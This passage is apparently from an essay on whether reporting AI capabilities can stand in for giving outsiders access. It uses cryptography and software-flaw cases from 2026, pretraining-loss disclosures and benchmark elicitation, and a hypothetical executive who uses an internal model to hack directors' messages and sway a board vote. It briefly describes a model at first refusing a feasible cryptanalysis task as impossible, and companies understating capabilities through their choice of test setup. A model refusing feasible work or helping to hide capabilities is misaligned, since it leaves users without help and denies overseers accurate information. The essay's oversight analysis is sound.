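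A scheme is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who understands the scheme has an independent 10% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), a scheme that needs 40 such people has about a 99% chance of being reported by at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). With five people the chance is 41%, and with two it is 19%. An executive who can give the retraining, the hacking and the record-keeping to AI systems may need only one or two people who understand the whole plan, and can choose those least likely to report it.

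## Does knowing of a capability help those who cannot use it?

Suppose one of those people reports the scheme anyway, and the directors learn exactly what the executive's model can do but still can't use it. People who favour reporting alone think this knowledge would help the directors a great deal, and people who favour sharing access doubt it. Several events in 2026 offer evidence on both sides.

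### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, some of them in the Netherlands (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster way to attack it. The model worked for about 60 hours with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and the work cost roughly $100,000.

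Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker but had left open whether anyone could find one. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had thought, which would make HAWK much less appealing.

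Anthropic published the attack, with working code, on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They didn't need Mythos Preview to do that. They also had more than a day to decide, because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so withdrawing it solved the problem completely.

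This is a good result for disclosure, but Anthropic had disclosed a specific finding, not just a capability. If it had announced only that its model could find weaknesses in signature schemes, HAWK's designers would have had no more reason to withdraw than the designers of any competing scheme.

It also helped that the HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so anyone who doubts it can try it. Anthropic's second result was harder to check. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to carry out, so people had to check the reasoning. The model took a week to devise the method, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Outsiders could at least start checking it straight away. A day after the announcement, a cryptography blog's *some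 notes about anthropics new results* (2026) judged the two results to be very different in quality, although the model was still unreleased.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

A language model starts its training by learning to predict the next fragment of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (2 in this example), and lower is better for both.

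OpenAI published these figures for its models on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Two days later, without using any of the models, METR had worked out how fast the losses were falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes what used to be a year's improvement in about 51 days.

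OpenAI's disclosure also prompted one from Anthropic. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), saying he was responding in kind to OpenAI. He also took up Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Under the proposal, a company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

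The sevenfold figure is harder to interpret. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of ordinary human research produced its gains all at once. If so, the burst may soon end, but it may continue or get faster if AI is doing the research. The published losses fit both explanations, and OpenAI holds the records that could show which is right.

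Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's losses hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator tracking only loss would have thought that OpenAI was making almost no progress, even though its models learned to reason during that time.

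### Scores that depend on the setup

Reports on capabilities usually rely on test scores, which depend on elicitation as well as on the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose tasks humans can solve. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The model achieved that score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

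Both figures are true, but a regulator would get a very different impression from each. On the standard setup, Astra is behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that wanted its model to look harmless could, without lying, report the lower figure while letting its staff use the better setup.

A company can also underestimate its model by accident. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attack on AES, Claude refused to try because it considered the task impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and it found the improved attack after several more days and a few more nudges. If the researcher had stopped after the first attempt, Anthropic could have reported in good faith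 that its model couldn't improve the attack.

Scores can also overstate how useful a model is. In March, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a well-known coding benchmark (METR, *Notes*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. Those abilities matter most for a company's lead.

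### Epoch's trial of real work

The research group Epoch AI tried another approach by giving models its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which Epoch grades by the standards it applies to people. They argue that benchmarks are a poor guide to such work, partly because benchmarks tend to contain only tasks that are easy to grade and because companies sometimes train their models for the test.

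In November, Epoch tried six models on real work, and none met its standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra averaged 65% in this trial, 17 points below Fable. The trial also revealed habits that would not show up in a single score, as the models often settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

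A more detailed report would have given readers more of what they could have learned by using the model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the index for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The newer Astra came first overall on a separate test of specialist work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) still found it bad at software engineering. Which model is better therefore depends on the job, so someone planning a defence against a model needs to know which jobs it does well.

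Some faults appeared only when people used the model for hours. Willison (2026) reports a complaint from Theo Browne, who tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Browne asked it to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later, it stopped and prompted him to choose which of two obscurely named video files one of its helpers should write to, and he had no way of knowing.

All these people were testing models that were public or soon would be. Nobody outside a company could run such a trial on its internal-only models without its permission. But not everyone who relied on the results needed access. Epoch used the models, and anyone who read its findings learned that the tie on the index was misleading. This supports giving access to a few capable testers, or to the inspectors discussed earlier, more than it supports giving access to everyone who needs to know what a model can do.

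### The PHP flaws

HAWK's designers could respond to the attack by abandoning HAWK, but software that millions of people depend on can't simply be abandoned. An estimated 70% of websites, for example, use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

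Word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them before website owners had installed the fixes, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

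To see why speed matters, suppose that 10% (an invented figure) of the servers still at risk install the fix each day. If attackers need a week to turn the news into a working attack, about 48% of the servers will still be vulnerable (0.9⁷). If AI cuts that to a day, 90% will be. If the news leaks before the fix exists, all of them will be vulnerable.

The outcome was better than many had feared, partly because site owners could also act on the news, for example by closing their websites for a few hours, which takes no AI. But the case shows a difficulty with disclosing findings instead of capabilities, because defenders and attackers both need to know where the flaw is. Anthropic could publish everything about HAWK because no one was using it, but it has acknowledged that researchers still need to decide what to do when a model breaks a cryptographic system that people rely on.

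### Single findings and continuous work

These cases suggest that disclosure can replace access when the insider's advantage is a specific finding that others can check and respond to. Others could do both with the HAWK attack and the PHP flaws, though the PHP fixes took time to spread. In both cases, the first finder's advantage ended once others had acted on the finding.

Strategy, persuasion and AI research are different because the advantage comes from repeating the work every day. A legislator who reads a perfect account of last week's strategic advice is no better prepared for next week's advice, which will account for whatever the legislator has done since.

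AI research is the example with the most data. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, outside forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all brought their forecasts forward. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Davidson (2026), another outsider, wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he now thought full automation was closer, and that progress was somewhat more likely to keep accelerating once it arrived.

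But better forecasts don't help anyone catch up. If a company works at twice the ordinary pace and a competitor works at the ordinary pace, the gap between them grows by three months of ordinary progress every quarter. The competitor would fall further behind even if it read an accurate report each quarter and made no mistakes.

The gap may not grow that steadily. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers who write code faster still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no clear bottleneck. This is hard for outsiders to settle because parts of METR's report are redacted. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's published graph and found that it also fitted a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, then a more moderate acceleration.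 Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks companies to publish more of the data that would help settle the question.

One weakness of the distinction between findings and continuous work is that a series of findings can amount to continuous work. Suppose an internal model discovers 20 new flaws a month, the company reports each one immediately, and software makers take a month to repair it. At any moment, the insider can still exploit about 20 flaws. If repairs take a week, the number falls to about five, but it never reaches zero while the model keeps finding more. Defenders who have the model, as in Project Glasswing, can find many of the flaws first.

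Second, people can sometimes answer a continuous advantage without matching it, by restricting whoever has it. The common limits that OpenAI proposed would work this way. A government doesn't need its own frontier model to tell a company to stop at a certain level, but it does need figures like the ones OpenAI published, and they have to be the right ones. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, as Lorica explains, and they could use the waiting time to invent better training methods.

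### One executive and seven directors

The executive from the earlier sections would have both kinds of advantage over the board. Suppose the executive wants the directors to approve a change to the company's rules that would make the executive almost impossible to remove. The change needs votes from four of the seven directors. Two are loyal, so the executive must win over two of the other five.

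As before, the internal model lets the executive read the directors' messages through a flaw in their messaging software. It also predicts each director's objections, drafts a different argument for each, and suggests raising the matter at the end of a long meeting in August.

A truthful report on the model would help a lot with the messages, even if the directors and the software's maker could not use the model themselves. If the report identified the flaw, the maker could fix it. Even if it revealed only that the model can break into common software, the directors could discuss the proposal in person and hire a security firm to examine their phones.

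The report would help less with the adviser. The directors would know to expect unusually good arguments, but they would have to answer them without similar help. They could still change the procedure, for instance by asking for independent legal advice, refusing private meetings or requiring five votes instead of four.

A made-up example shows how much this might achieve. Suppose each of the five undecided directors would have a 10% chance of voting for the change if nobody had an AI adviser, 30% if only the executive had one, and 20% if the directors had one too. If they decide independently, the executive's chances are as follows.

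| Situation | Chance of winning one vote | Chance of winning at least one of four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the adviser | 8% | 29% |
| Only the executive has it | 47% | 92% |
| Only the executive has it, but the change needs five votes | 16% | 51% |
| Both sides have it | 26% | 70% |
| Both sides have it, and the change needs five votes | 6% | 21% |

With these numbers, a report that led the directors to require five votes would help them more than access to the adviser would. This result depends on the figures chosen and on the directors being able to change the rule before the executive's proposal comes up. The last column shows why a continuous advantage is hard to counter permanently. The executive can bring a slightly different proposal to the next meeting, and the model will have learned from the previous meeting.

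A log of the executive's sessions would give the board evidence of intent, which neither the report nor access provides. If the log showed that the executive had asked the adviser to find out which director was worried about money, and why, the board could check that single finding and respond by dismissing the executive. The directors could also read the advice itself and get some of the benefit of the adviser, though only after the executive had. If they read the log after the vote, it might be too late to help.

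However, a careful executive could make the log look innocent. Any chief executive might ask, "Help me prepare for Tuesday's board meeting," and chief executives already pay lawyers and bankers for similar advice. The model might produce a brilliant plan for dividing the board without the executive asking for one. A director reading the log would have to decide whether ordinary persuasion becomes misconduct when it is this skillful, and no current rule makes it misconduct.

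Equal access deals with that case better because it doesn't require anyone to prove wrongdoing. Under the parity rule that Davidson and colleagues propose, the directors could give the same model the executive's proposal and ask what the proposal would allow, whom it would benefit and what the strongest objections are. They could do this before the vote and again for every later version.

The directors would also need to use the model well. The executive has engineers who have spent months adapting it, whereas a director may have two hours a week and the standard setup. The same model can do much better with a setup designed for it, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. The directors would therefore need the executive's tools and someone independent who knew how to use them.
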